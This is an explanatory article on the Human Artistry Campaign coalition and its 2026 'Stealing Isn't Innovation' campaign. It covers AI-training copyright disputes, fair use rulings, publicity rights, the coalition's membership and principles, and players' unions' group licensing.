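# The Human Artistry Campaign, the coalition behind "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

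## The groups in the coalition and the rights they defend

On 22 January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition, bought full-page newspaper advertisements to accuse AI companies of theft. Its members include organisations that represent record labels, music publishers, actors, screenwriters, journalists, photographers and professional football players. The advertisements launched the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign, which attacked technology companies for the "illegal mass harvesting of copyrighted works" and urged them to take licences instead, IPWatchdog reported in *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft*. A licence is permission from a rights holder to use a work or a likeness, usually for payment and on set terms.

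The coalition launched on 16 March 2023 with more than 40 members, according to the RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023). This was nearly three years before the January 2026 campaign.

What the campaign calls "theft" is, as a legal claim, copyright infringement, and in the autumn of 2026 American courts were still considering whether training a generative model infringes copyright. Some of the coalition's members own the copyrights in dispute, while others own few or none and care more about who may use their faces and voices.

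### Why training involves copying

A generative model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These start as random values, so at first the model produces nonsense. During AI training, software runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the example, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

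The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, works through the procedure with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes likelier, then moves on to the following word, and so on through the passage and through a vast number of other passages. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words.)

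A developer needs a copy of the sentence to do any of this. Developers download or scrape material from the web, buy it, or take it from collections that others have assembled. They then filter out what they don't want. Filtering for LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images, removed 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Developers strip "next" buttons, counts of likes and sometimes the author's name from what remains, then merge collections. The Pile, a text dataset used to train a number of language models, combines 22 smaller sets, including Books3, a set of full-length books. Developers may also give a favoured source extra weight by including its documents more than once. By the time training starts, a single work may have been copied several times.

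Coalition members have joined a dispute over whether a further copy remains inside the finished model. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that weights are only "large strings of numbers" recording statistical relationships, and it and other commenters described verbatim output as a rare fault. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association in the coalition, replied that a model that can reproduce an article in effect contains a copy of it. Universal Music Group, one of the three major record companies, pointed to 500 cases in which a plain request for the lyrics of a well-known song produced nearly identical text.

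The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, give a more convincing account than either camp. They say the patterns a model learns can be abstract or extremely specific, and the most specific patterns are the memorised text itself. If so, whether a model contains a copy depends on the work. A lyric that appears on thousands of web pages may be stored in the weights almost whole, while a photograph that appeared once on an obscure page probably isn't.

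This matters less than the heated argument suggests, because the copies in the dataset are made first. Deleting the dataset afterwards does little to help a developer. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the Office's view that later disposal of the data does not change the infringement analysis.

### Copyright and fair use

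Copyright covers original works of authorship, such as novels, news reports, photographs and recordings. A work needs only a little originality to qualify. The owner receives exclusive rights, including the right to reproduce the work and to make derivative works from it, such as translations or film versions. Anyone else who wants to do these things needs a licence or a legal exception.

Copyright often belongs to someone other than the person who did the creative work. American law generally treats an employer as the author of what its employees write or film as part of their job, so a newspaper normally owns its staff reporters' articles and a studio normally owns its films.

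Fair use is the exception that matters most to AI developers. It allows some copying without permission, and a judge decides case by case on four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new;
2. the nature of the original work, with more protection for imaginative writing than for factual material;
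3. how much of the work the user took;
4. the effect on the market for the original, or on its potential market.

The factors can favor different sides, as they did in Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a legal search tool with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of court opinions that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, hearing the case in a federal trial court in Delaware, found that the second and third factors favored Ross but still ruled against it. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the judge treated market effect as the most important of the four factors and held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools.

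The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that result on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that the judges found Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" because training was only an intermediate step towards a product that competed with Westlaw.

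Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright when there are only one or a few ways to express an idea. The bigger limitation for the coalition is that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, as Law360 noted in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool returned passages from court opinions and generated no new text.

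Early decisions on generative models leaned toward the AI companies. In 2025, two California judges ruling on suits by authors against Anthropic and Meta found the training itself transformative. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path-Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* notes that the Anthropic judge refused to excuse a permanent library of pirated books. The Copyright Office took a similar position on the first of the four fair use factors, writing that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use*, 2025). That position covers only one factor, and JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) cautions that the 2025 rulings leave room for claims about market harm.

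Much of the fight has therefore moved to market harm. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief in the consolidated New York litigation against OpenAI, arguing that robust markets for training licences already exist and that courts should count damage to them. This argument risks being circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the use is not fair, so the missing fee cannot by itself prove the use unfair. But the argument gets stronger with every licence an AI company signs, because the market is then no longer hypothetical.

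Later that month, a California judge hearing music publishers' case against Anthropic called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges were still deciding a question that the coalition's advertisements had presented as settled nine months earlier.

### The right of publicity, and one trading card

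Football players' main asset is the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their identity. Athletes usually call it "name, image and likeness", or NIL. It comes from state law, through statutes in some states and court decisions in others. Players have little stake as copyright owners.

The right of publicity got its name from a 1953 case about baseball cards, Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum. Two gum makers had competing claims to players' pictures, and a federal appeals court held that "a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph". Most states now recognise such a right, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), but its scope varies widely. Illinois protects any attribute that identifies a person to an ordinary viewer. Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina have no right of publicity.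 Many states limit it to commercial uses such as advertising, endorsements and merchandise.

Copyright cannot fill the gaps, because it does not protect a person's identity, even when somebody has captured that identity in a photograph.

Take a trading card that shows a quarterback throwing a pass. A freelance photographer took the picture from the sideline and sells it through an agency. The photographer, or the agency if the contract transfers the rights, owns the copyright. The quarterback owns none of it, however famous the throw. (Had he taken a selfie in the locker room, he would normally own the copyright in that.)

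To print an NFL player's card, the manufacturer needs a copyright licence for the photograph and a separate licence for the player's likeness. Players commonly sell the likeness licence through their union, in a single contract covering many players. If the manufacturer has only one of the two licences, the holder of the other right can sue. The manufacturer may also need a trademark licence for the team's logo on the helmet.

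A newspaper that runs the same photograph with its game report still needs the agency's permission, but generally not the quarterback's. California's right-of-publicity statute, for instance, exempts uses in news, public affairs and sports accounts.

If an AI developer scrapes a scan of the card and trains an image model on it, the developer has copied the photograph. The photographer therefore has a copyright claim, and its success depends on whether the copying is fair use. The quarterback has no copyright claim, and his publicity claim also looks weak in a state that requires commercial use of the likeness, because nobody has yet put his face on a product or in an advertisement.

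Some months later, a shop asks the finished model for a realistic picture of the quarterback holding a sports drink and uses it in an advertisement. The picture is a digital replica, meaning a realistic computer-generated imitation of a real person's voice or appearance, and this time the quarterback has the good claim. Courts have already applied ordinary publicity law to computer versions of athletes, as the Third Circuit did in Hart v. Electronic Arts (2013), a case about the avatars of football players in a video game. The photographer has little basis for a claim unless the new picture closely resembles the original photograph. If it does, both of them may have a case.

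A developer can clear both rights in advance. Getty Images, the photo agency, told the Copyright Office that when it licenses pictures for a commercial image model, it selects ones whose publicity and privacy rights, as well as copyright, have been cleared for commercial use. This clearance costs money and requires record-keeping, and it is part of what the coalition's members sell.

### What each kind of member owns or bargains for

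**Trade associations** in the coalition mostly represent companies that own copyrights. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) represents more than 1,600 recorded-music companies, including Sony, Universal and Warner, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI booms, campaign defending 'irreplaceable role of human artistry'*. The National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) represents music publishers, from the major labels' publishing arms to small independents. Music has both associations because a recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the recording, which labels typically control, and one in the words and melody, which publishers control on behalf of songwriters. If courts decide that AI training requires a licence, these companies would be among the first to receive licence fees.

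**Unions of performers and writers** bargain over pay and conditions, and their members often own no copyright in the finished work. SAG-AFTRA represented about 160,000 people in 2023, including screen actors, recording artists and broadcasters. No Film School's *Stealing Isn't Innovation* lists the Writers Guild of America among the unions behind the January 2026 campaign. The guild represents more than ten thousand writers, mostly in film and television. A screenwriter who has sold a script to a studio usually has no copyright to enforce against an AI company and has to rely on the union contract for protection. Actors usually have no copyright in the film either, but publicity law covers their voices and faces, so it matters to them nearly as much as it does to athletes.

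**The NewsGuild** is a journalists' union with tens of thousands of members in North American newsrooms and related workplaces. Most write for employers who own the articles.

Members of **photographers' societies** tend to run their own businesses and keep their own copyrights. Professional Photographers of America has tens of thousands of members, many of them running portrait and wedding studios, and the American Society of Media Photographers has several thousand who work mainly for publications and commercial clients. Self-employed photographers whose work is copied for AI training have the kind of direct copyright grievance the advertisements described.

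**Players associations** are the labour unions of professional athletes, and in the coalition they defend athletes' likeness rights. The NFL Players Association (NFLPA) represents roughly two thousand football players at any one time. The Trichordist's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces Artificial Intelligence Principles to Sustain Artists* lists it among the founding members in March 2023, along with the baseball and ice hockey players' unions.

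Several of these organisations are usually on opposite sides of negotiations. A later membership list, which IMPALA published in *Human Artistry Campaign Adds 25+ New Members*, includes both the News Media Alliance, which represents newspaper owners, and the NewsGuild, the union that negotiates with those owners over wages. SAG-AFTRA bargains with the major labels over terms for recording artists, and the labels' association is also a member. Songwriters' groups on the list have long argued with publishers about how to divide royalties.

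Even in the trading card example, interests conflict, because the photographer would like to sell the picture to any buyer and the player may want to refuse some of them. The coalition's groups can all agree that an AI company should ask permission and pay, but it is harder to settle who should be paid and in what shares. Copyright law, for example, imposes no general duty on a newspaper to share a training fee with the reporters who wrote the articles.

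## How the coalition was founded in March 2023 and how it grew

The music industry started the coalition, and other trades joined it. Music companies had reason to move early because they remembered Napster, the file-sharing service that launched in 1999 and let listeners copy songs without paying. TheWrap's *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI* credits the founders with avoiding "the Napster mistake". The coalition made the same point in an April 2023 release, which IMPALA reprinted: "Creators aren't waiting to be invited to the table this time."

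### Music and the law in early 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by March people could ask a chatbot for lyrics in the style of a favourite singer. Two songwriting services, Boomy and Soundful, supplied melodies and beats within seconds. Rolling Stone India's *A Bunch of Top Music Advocates Want to Ensure AI Doesn’t Replace* pointed out that no tool could yet produce a finished pop song of Grammy standard. Complete Music Update's *Music industry organisations back Human Artistry Campaign* (2023) predicted that AI would compete first with background and mood music.

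Tencent Music Entertainment, a Chinese streaming company, had already released more than 1,000 tracks with AI-generated vocals, and one had passed 100 million streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI booms, campaign defending ‘irreplaceable role of human artistry’ sees membership*. The DJ David Guetta had used AI tools to write and record a new "Eminem" track without Eminem's involvement. Like the trading card, the track raises questions about both copyright and likeness.

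When the coalition launched on 16 March 2023, the law on AI and copyright was unsettled. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind an image generator, in Britain and the United States, but neither case had come to trial. A British government agency had proposed a copyright exception for data mining by AI developers, but the government had put the plan on hold. On the day of the launch, the U.S. Copyright Office announced a review of AI and set out its policy on registering AI-assisted works. It would register a work if a human had led the creative process and used AI as a tool, but not if the human had only typed a prompt.

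### The launch and the people behind it

The coalition presented itself that day with a panel at South by Southwest, an annual music, film and technology festival in Austin, Texas. Rob Levine, an editor at the music magazine Billboard, moderated the panel, which was titled "Welcome to the Machine: Art in the Age of A.I." The speakers were songwriter and voice actor Dan Navarro, singer-songwriter Jessy Wilson, and Erin Reilly, a University of Texas professor who works on immersive technology. The panel included no athletes or photographers, and its only journalist was the moderator.

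The launch release quoted eight leaders of member groups, seven of them men. HITS Daily Double's *ChatGBT Wrote This Story*, an otherwise jokey trade report, mentioned some "blowback" in the business over how "overwhelmingly male" the project's representatives were.

Accounts differ slightly on who started the campaign. Music Business Worldwide's topic page *Human Artistry Campaign* names the RIAA and the NMPA, the trade associations for record companies and music publishers. Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) credits "the US record industry", which strictly speaking excludes the publishers. Graphic Artists Guild's *The Guild Joins the Human Artistry Campaign* (2023), written the day after the launch by a founding member from outside music, says the project "originated within the music community" and then widened.

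The launch release fits all three accounts. Seven of the eight leaders it quoted ran or represented music organisations, and the eighth was Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, a union that represents recording artists as well as actors. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, also listed SAG-AFTRA among its partners "in the music community", along with the RIAA, the NMPA and the royalty collector SoundExchange. Music Business Worldwide's account is the most specific and probably the best, though none of these sources describes who first contacted whom.

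The coalition's public face is Moiya McTier, an astrophysicist and folklorist with a doctorate from Columbia University. During the 2023 Hollywood strikes, TheWrap reported that the coalition had hired her as "explainer-in-chief". Her usual title since then has been senior adviser. According to her speaker biography for CES, the consumer technology trade show, she used machine learning in her own research and wants people, especially creative people, to be able to choose how they engage with AI. WWSG, the agency that books her talks, calls her the coalition's "lead spokesperson and lobbyist".

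She works closely with the largest members. Before a Senate hearing in April 2024, she appeared on a SAG-AFTRA podcast with Crabtree-Ireland and Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA. They discussed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law that would give every person a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness.

The coalition's funders are not public. A November 2024 copy of its web page carried its *Core Principles for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a petition and a list of members, but listed no officers, board, budget or donors. The launch release gave a contact email address at the coalition's own domain, though the RIAA also published the release among its press statements.

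"Hired" suggests that somebody pays McTier, but there appears to be no public record of which members contribute or how much. The RIAA and the NMPA seem most likely to have paid the early costs, since they reportedly formed the coalition and both already employed lobbyists in Washington, but this is a guess. The coalition also doesn't appear to have published any rules for deciding its position when members disagree.

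### The seven principles

What members have in common on paper is a list of seven principles, which the RIAA release printed in full at the launch.

Principle 1 is that technology "has long empowered human expression" and that AI will be no different, and it makes no demands. The coalition lists piano rolls, guitar pedals, synthesizers and drum machines as inventions musicians have used, and it welcomes AI for recommending songs, identifying recordings and processing payments. Producers who already use such software can sign this comfortably, as can SoundExchange (2023), which collects digital royalties for more than 600,000 music creators and describes itself as a technology organisation. The coalition can also point to the principle when accused of simply opposing AI. Complete Music Update noted that the founders were keen not to look like Luddites.

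The campaign's second principle is that human-created works "will continue to play an essential role in our lives", because only people can create works with this kind of meaning. Complete Music Update replied, "Yeah, maybe." Tencent's 100 million streams suggest that many people will listen to a synthetic voice, although a stream count doesn't measure how much the song meant to them.

The principle addresses performers' fear of being replaced, but it gives them nothing to enforce. For example, an audiobook publisher could replace its narrators with a synthetic voice without breaking any of the seven principles, as long as it licensed the voice and all the training material and labelled the result.

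Principle 3 contains the coalition's main demands. It requires AI developers to get permission from the copyright owner for every work they train on, including works used to train a pre-trained model they adopted from someone else. It also requires anyone using "performers’ and athletes’ voices and likenesses" to get their consent and pay a fair market price for each specific use.

Pairing the copyright demand with the consent demand gave the players associations a place in what might otherwise have been a copyright campaign. Their interest stems from how they earn money from players' identities. The copyright demand favours the owners of works, while the consent demand favours performers and athletes.

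The difference could set singers against their labels. Music Business Worldwide cited an article by Ran Geffen Levy, the head of an Israeli music company, who imagined software sold under a famous artist's name that writes new songs in that artist's style. He argued that such a product would need a licence for the artist's likeness, a right that typically belongs to the artist or the estate, not the label or the publisher.

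The coalition calls its copyright demand "free-market licensing", meaning that every owner should be free to set a price for AI training or refuse it. American law sometimes replaces such bargaining with a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use a work at an official rate. SoundExchange itself administers one, which lets internet and satellite radio services play recordings without asking each owner.

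Principle 3 describes permission as an existing legal requirement. Courts had not yet settled whether copyright law required it. Publicity laws varied from state to state, so the coalition soon called for a federal right.

At the launch, the coalition called for "compliance with all relevant state and federal laws" in the heading of this principle. By November 2024 it had dropped that phrase, perhaps because so many members were by then outside the United States, and called instead for licences "from all rightsholders". The new wording better fits the trading card case, which involved two licences.

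In principle 4, the coalition asks governments not to create new exemptions from copyright or other intellectual property law for AI developers. Britain had just proposed one. UK Music, the umbrella body of the British music industry, had campaigned against it and joined the coalition in April 2023, as Cooke reported in *UK Music signs up to the Human Artistry Campaign* (2023).

The principle has less effect in the United States, where developers rely mainly on fair use. Fair use is an old exception, so a ruling that it covers AI training would not create a new exemption. The original text mainly protected copyright owners. The later version adds the right of publicity to the laws from which AI "must not receive exemptions", a change that suits actors and athletes.

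In principle 5, the coalition asks that copyright protect only human creativity, not "output solely created and generated by machines". Session musicians, illustrators and composers of background music gain most, because a client who replaces them with a machine gets a product that anyone may copy. Record companies and publishers are making a concession, because a label that released fully automated music would have no copyright in it to sell. The position matched the Copyright Office's policy of the same day, but not British law, which protects computer-generated works.

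Under Principle 6, developers should keep complete records of the works, performances and likenesses they used and how they used them. Large companies can hire investigators and lawyers to find out whether a developer copied their catalogue, but a wedding photographer generally can't. In a 2024 statement that the Directors Guild of America republished (DGA, 2024), Professional Photographers of America said that photographers have to display their best work publicly to attract clients, which makes it easy to scrape.

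The coalition also wants a label on purely AI-generated content "describing all inputs and methodology". Read literally, this is unworkable, because an image from a model trained on the filtered LAION-5B collection would need a label covering about five billion pictures. A public register of training data would be more realistic.

Under principle 7, policymakers should consider creators' interests and give creators "a seat at the table" when writing rules for AI. In practice, their representatives would come from trade associations and unions, so every organisation on the list gains from this principle.

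None of the seven principles covers how companies that receive licence fees should share them with the people who made the work. Leaving this out made it easier for labels and musicians, or newspaper owners and reporters, to sign the same document.

### Who was on the founding list

The RIAA's copy of the release lists 45 organisations. Sorted by trade, they look like this:

| Field | Number | Members |
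|---|---|---|
| Music | 31 | RIAA, NMPA, Recording Academy, American Federation of Musicians, ASCAP and 26 others |
| Photography and illustration | 4 | Professional Photographers of America, American Photographic Artists, Graphic Artists Guild, Concept Art Association |
| Books and news | 3 | Association of American Publishers, Authors Guild, News Media Alliance |
| Sport | 3 | Players associations of the NFL, Major League Baseball and the NHL |
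| Acting | 2 | SAG-AFTRA, International Federation of Actors |
| Union federations | 2 | AFL-CIO and its Department for Professional Employees |

More than two thirds of the founders came from music. They included record companies' associations, ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, and the Rhythm & Blues Foundation, a charity. The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog, is listed in the same way as the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, which represents millions of workers.

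The list was still changing on launch day. Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA and over 30 other groups launch AI campaign* gave a shorter list than the RIAA's. It left out the NFL Players Association, which is on the RIAA's list, and included BMI, another royalty collector, which is not.

Setting aside the federations, only five of the founders were unions that bargain directly with employers: SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and the three players associations. Without the athletes, the coalition would have started with two such unions and many music trade groups. The AFL-CIO's name also helped, because politicians could see from it that organised labour was on the same side as the record companies.

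Film and television writers, film directors and newsroom unions had not signed. Neither had the American Society of Media Photographers, although two other photographers' groups had.

### When the missing groups joined

The NewsGuild appears on the membership list of 6 April 2023, so it joined within three weeks of the launch.

The Directors Guild of America and the American Society of Media Photographers joined later, sometime between April 2023, when neither was on the coalition's list, and November 2024, when both were on its website.

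An April 2024 press release from the Directors Guild of America (DGA) doesn't establish whether the guild had joined the coalition by then. It listed the guild and the coalition as separate supporters of a bill, introduced by then-congressman Adam Schiff, that would make AI developers disclose their training data. But it also listed the RIAA and SAG-AFTRA separately, and both had been members since the first day. The photographers' society later backed the January 2026 campaign by name, according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026), more than a year after it first appears as a member.

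The Writers Guild of America's membership in the coalition is doubtful. Neither of the two unions that make it up, West and East, appears on the lists of March 2023, April 2023 or November 2024. The November 2024 list does include the Writers Guild of Canada and the International Affiliation of Writers Guilds, an umbrella body to which both American guilds belong.

No Film School counted the guild among the organisations "involved" in the January 2026 campaign, and RouteNote's *Hundreds of US creators back “Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign against AI firms* says the guild backed it. The guild may have joined the coalition during 2025, but the evidence supports only that it endorsed the campaign.

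Meanwhile, the guilds also worked with other partners on AI. In March 2024, both guilds signed a letter to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with the NewsGuild and a broadcast workers' union, according to the western guild's *Know Your Rights* page.

### From 45 members to more than 180

The April 2023 member list has 73 names. Many of the new members were foreign, including associations of independent record labels in Argentina, Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. The National Association of Voice Actors also joined, as did the Center for Individual Freedom, a conservative advocacy group that was now in the same coalition as the AFL-CIO.

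Smaller organisations followed over the next two years. AWP (2023), an association of university writing programmes, announced in May 2023 that it had joined, and separately backed the Writers Guild's strike in the same statement. Gramex (2023), a Finnish royalty society, signed in December and said that "hundreds of organisations from more than 30 countries" had already signed, but the coalition's website listed only 184 members eleven months later.

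That list of 184 extends well beyond music. It includes both big American teachers' unions, the stage and film crews of IATSE, choreographers, literary agents and nature photographers. Music organisations still make up well over half of it, and some entries overlap. IFPI, the international federation of record companies, appears under its own name and again through national groups in Chile, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. The Directors Guild of Canada is listed twice. At least one early member, the UK Publishers Association, is no longer on the list.

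Growth then levelled off. AGMA (2025), the union of American opera singers and dancers, joined in February 2025. Its statement still gave the coalition's membership as "70+", a figure nearly two years out of date. In January 2026 Hypebot's *Musicians ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign Launches* put the number at 180, about the same as in late 2024.

Joining seems to have been easy, which helps explain the coalition's fast early growth. News/Media Alliance's *Statement* says that the publishers' association "signed on to principles". Fair Trade Music International became an "official supporter", and American Photographic Artists announced "an association with" the coalition (APA, 2023). The statements from AWP, Gramex and AGMA don't mention dues, votes or any duty to take part in lobbying, though AWP did urge its members to sign the coalition's petition.

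Associations Now's *Arts Groups Launch Coalition to Address Impacts of AI* (2023) gives the best account of what membership meant for an ordinary member. The Professional Audiobook Narrators Association, with about 550 members, joined because SAG-AFTRA encouraged it to. Its chief executive, Emily Ellet, had no figures on lost work but reported that some narrators felt they were losing jobs to AI voices. The association had no direct role in running the coalition, but Ellet said it gained "strength in numbers" and the chance to be seen beside "heavy hitters in the industry".

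Members therefore commit publicly to the seven principles and, as far as the available statements show, to little else. They can still negotiate their own licences, bring their own lawsuits or strike against another member. The coalition's size is a fair measure of how many organisations agree with the principles, but not of how many would spend money or staff time on them.

The coalition's membership quadrupled between March 2023 and November 2024, but it still had the same three players associations.

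## Why athletes' unions joined

The football, baseball and hockey players' unions were founding members of the coalition, which predates the January 2026 campaign.

None of the three unions appears to have explained publicly why it joined, and the launch release on the RIAA website quoted none of their leaders. Their reasons can only be inferred from what they sell, who their allies are and what they have asked the government for. The money they earn from players' identities is the best explanation, while their ties to other unions explain less than one might expect. The coalition probably wanted famous athletes on its list too, but there is little direct evidence of that.

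### How group licensing works

Madden NFL, a video game from Electronic Arts (EA), contains recognisable versions of professional football players. Negotiating with each player would be impractical, and the game would suffer if even a few refused, so EA buys a group licence, a single contract in which the players' union sells the right to use many players' names and likenesses.

Players grant their union the exclusive right to license their names, images and likenesses for products that feature a group of players. In football, a group means six or more players, according to Front Office Sports' *Shedeur Sanders Banked Record $17.7M in NFLPA Group Licensing Income* (2026). In baseball, it means three or more. Players can still sell their own endorsements, as Cleveland quarterback Shedeur Sanders has done with Gatorade and Delta Airlines.

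The union has its own company do the selling. The football union, the NFLPA, created NFL Players Inc. in 1994, and trading cards and collectibles brought in about 85% of the company's revenue in its first year, according to the NFLPA's *The Players' Voice Magazine 2024* (2024). The baseball union's equivalent is MLB Players, Inc.

Another firm, OneTeam Partners, now does much of the negotiating. The football and baseball unions founded it in 2019 with the investment company RedBird Capital, which sold its stake in 2022. Front Office Sports reports that OneTeam negotiates group licences for nearly all the major sports unions, including those in women's basketball and men's soccer. The NFLPA owns 45% of the firm, according to Awful Announcing's *NFLPA, OneTeam Partners in legal tangle over stock options*, and has been investigating its own ties to the firm. The union can therefore profit from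 players' likenesses both through royalties and as a part-owner of the firm that sells the licences.

The main buyers of licences in football are EA for games, Fanatics for jerseys, and Panini for trading cards until Fanatics took over that licence in April 2026. A manufacturer that doesn't buy a licence risks a lawsuit. Law360's *NFL Players Union Settles Trading Card Licensing Dispute* describes a settlement between the NFLPA and a Texas company that had allegedly sold cards of players without the union's permission.

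The players then receive part of what the buyers pay. Those whose jerseys and cards sell best get far more than the rest, and rookies often get the most because products with their names are new.

### What the licences are worth

Unions in the United States file annual accounts with the Department of Labor. From the NFLPA's filing, Front Office Sports calculated that group licensing brought in $297 million in the year to 28 February 2026, up 47% from $202.6 million the year before. NFL Players Inc. manages the group rights of more than 2,000 active players, according to the NFLPA. An equal split would therefore give each player a little under $150,000:

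$297,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = $148,500

The $297 million is gross income, before the union and its companies cover their costs, and a few players receive a large part of what is then paid out. Sanders received $17.7 million in one season, while his salary averaged about $1 million a year. Travis Hunter, another rookie, received $12.8 million, and the star quarterback Patrick Mahomes received just over $8 million. The filings record money when the union pays it out, not when a player earns it, so individual totals vary sharply from year to year.

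Sanders's total includes both group income and money from a personal contract with Panini, a union source told Front Office Sports for *Shedeur Sanders's $17.7M in Licensing Income Was Mostly From Trading Cards* (2026).

These figures are from 2026, so they can't explain a decision made in March 2023. Trading cards account for much of the recent jump. They brought in $93.1 million, up from $39.6 million a year earlier, and averaged nearly $29 million between 2016 and 2025.

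The union's 2019 filing better shows what it had at stake when it joined. That year it reported $56.8 million from EA, more than $30 million from Fanatics for jerseys and $30 million from Panini. EA, the largest customer of the three, was thus already paying for computer-generated football players years before image generators became popular.

Those generators can now make a realistic picture of a quarterback at almost no cost. If anyone could sell such pictures without permission, card makers and game publishers would have less reason to buy a licence. That gave the NFLPA a financial motive to support the coalition's demand for consent and payment, whether or not its leaders said so.

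### Avatars and batting averages

Group licences are valuable only to the extent that the law requires buyers to get them. Several disputes over sports games show roughly where that requirement ends.

Ryan Hart played quarterback for Rutgers University in the early 2000s. EA's NCAA Football series included a Rutgers quarterback with his shirt number, height, weight and wristband, but not his name. College rules at the time barred players from taking payment for such uses, so Hart received nothing. He sued EA, which argued that video games are protected speech, like novels and films.

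The Third Circuit ruled for Hart in 2013, two to one. It asked whether EA had transformed his identity into something new or reproduced it. The digital Hart played college football for Rutgers in a realistic stadium, as the real one had. Users could edit the avatar's appearance, but the court did not think this was enough to change the result.

Sam Keller, a former Arizona State quarterback, had brought a similar case in California. The Ninth Circuit sided with him two months later, also by two votes to one. EA then settled with the college players, so neither case reached a full trial. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit also allowed retired NFL players to pursue claims over their avatars in Madden. EA had been paying the union to use current players' likenesses but had no licence for those of the retired players.

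The rulings gave college players a right they could sell, but they have no union to sell it for them. Front Office Sports describes a continuing argument over who may negotiate with EA on the players' behalf, a job that unions do in the professional leagues.

C.B.C. Distribution and Marketing v. MLB Advanced Media went against the players. C.B.C. ran fantasy baseball games, in which customers pick a team of real players and score points from their results. For about ten years it had bought a licence from the baseball union. In 2005 the union gave the rights to MLB Advanced Media, the league's internet company, and C.B.C. asked a court to declare that it needed no licence.

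In 2007 the Eighth Circuit agreed with C.B.C. The judges accepted that using players' names and statistics for profit met Missouri's definition of a publicity violation. But they held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech outweighed the players' claim, because the information was already public. They added that players earn good money from playing and endorsements anyway.

A company will probably need an athlete's permission to make a recognisable copy of their body and playing style, such as an AI-generated video of a pitcher on the mound, which resembles Hart's case. It probably won't need permission to use only names and records, as in a chatbot that lists the pitcher's strikeout totals, which resembles C.B.C.'s case.

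The comparison is only approximate. The courts were applying different states' laws, and all of these rulings came before generative AI.

### What the baseball union asked for

The fullest statement on AI from a company owned by a players' union came from Shawn McDonald, senior vice president for business and legal affairs at MLB Players, Inc. He testified at a US Patent and Trademark Office hearing on 5 August 2024, and his testimony appears in the transcript, *Name, Image, and Likeness Protection in the Age of AI*.

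McDonald described two kinds of harm from unlicensed use. It takes money from players and makes their names less valuable to paying customers. It can also tie a player to a product or an opinion he dislikes, which McDonald considered a serious risk when many brands have political associations. He thought AI had made these harms much more likely by making fake images easy to produce, though it had not created them. He did not object to AI content as long as the athlete approved it and was paid.

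McDonald said existing federal law helps only in part. The Lanham Act, the main trademark statute, lets a person sue over a false endorsement, but only if consumers are likely to be confused about whether it is real. Proving likely confusion takes many kinds of evidence and a lot of money. He counted nearly a dozen states that offered no right of publicity or only an uncertain one.

He therefore asked for a federal law that would let individuals sue for damages and for court orders against further use. He wanted it to cover every unauthorised replica, whether or not AI had made it, because viewers often can't tell the difference and the damage is the same. He also wanted it to protect nicknames, signatures, shirt numbers, playing records and performance data as well as faces and voices, and he proposed an exception for contemporaneous news reporting.

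That last request goes much too far. It would give players control over the statistics that C.B.C. won the right to use. That ruling rested on the Constitution, so Congress could not simply overturn it with a statute. A documentary about an old World Series might also need permission, unless it fell under one of the "narrow exceptions" that McDonald said the company would accept.

The U.S. Copyright Office had proposed a more limited law a few days earlier. Video game companies wanted an even narrower one in some respects. Bijou Mgbojikwe of the Entertainment Software Association, their trade association, told the USPTO hearing that a realistic digital replica "is a video game character", so a careless definition could cover ordinary games.

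| Question | MLB Players, Inc. | Copyright Office | Entertainment Software Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the law cover? | Almost anything that identifies a person, including statistics | Realistic digital replicas only | A precisely defined kind of replica |
| May states give stronger protection? | Yes | Yes | No, federal law should replace similar state rights |
| May people transfer the right? | Yes, by assignment or licence | By licence only | No position at the hearing |
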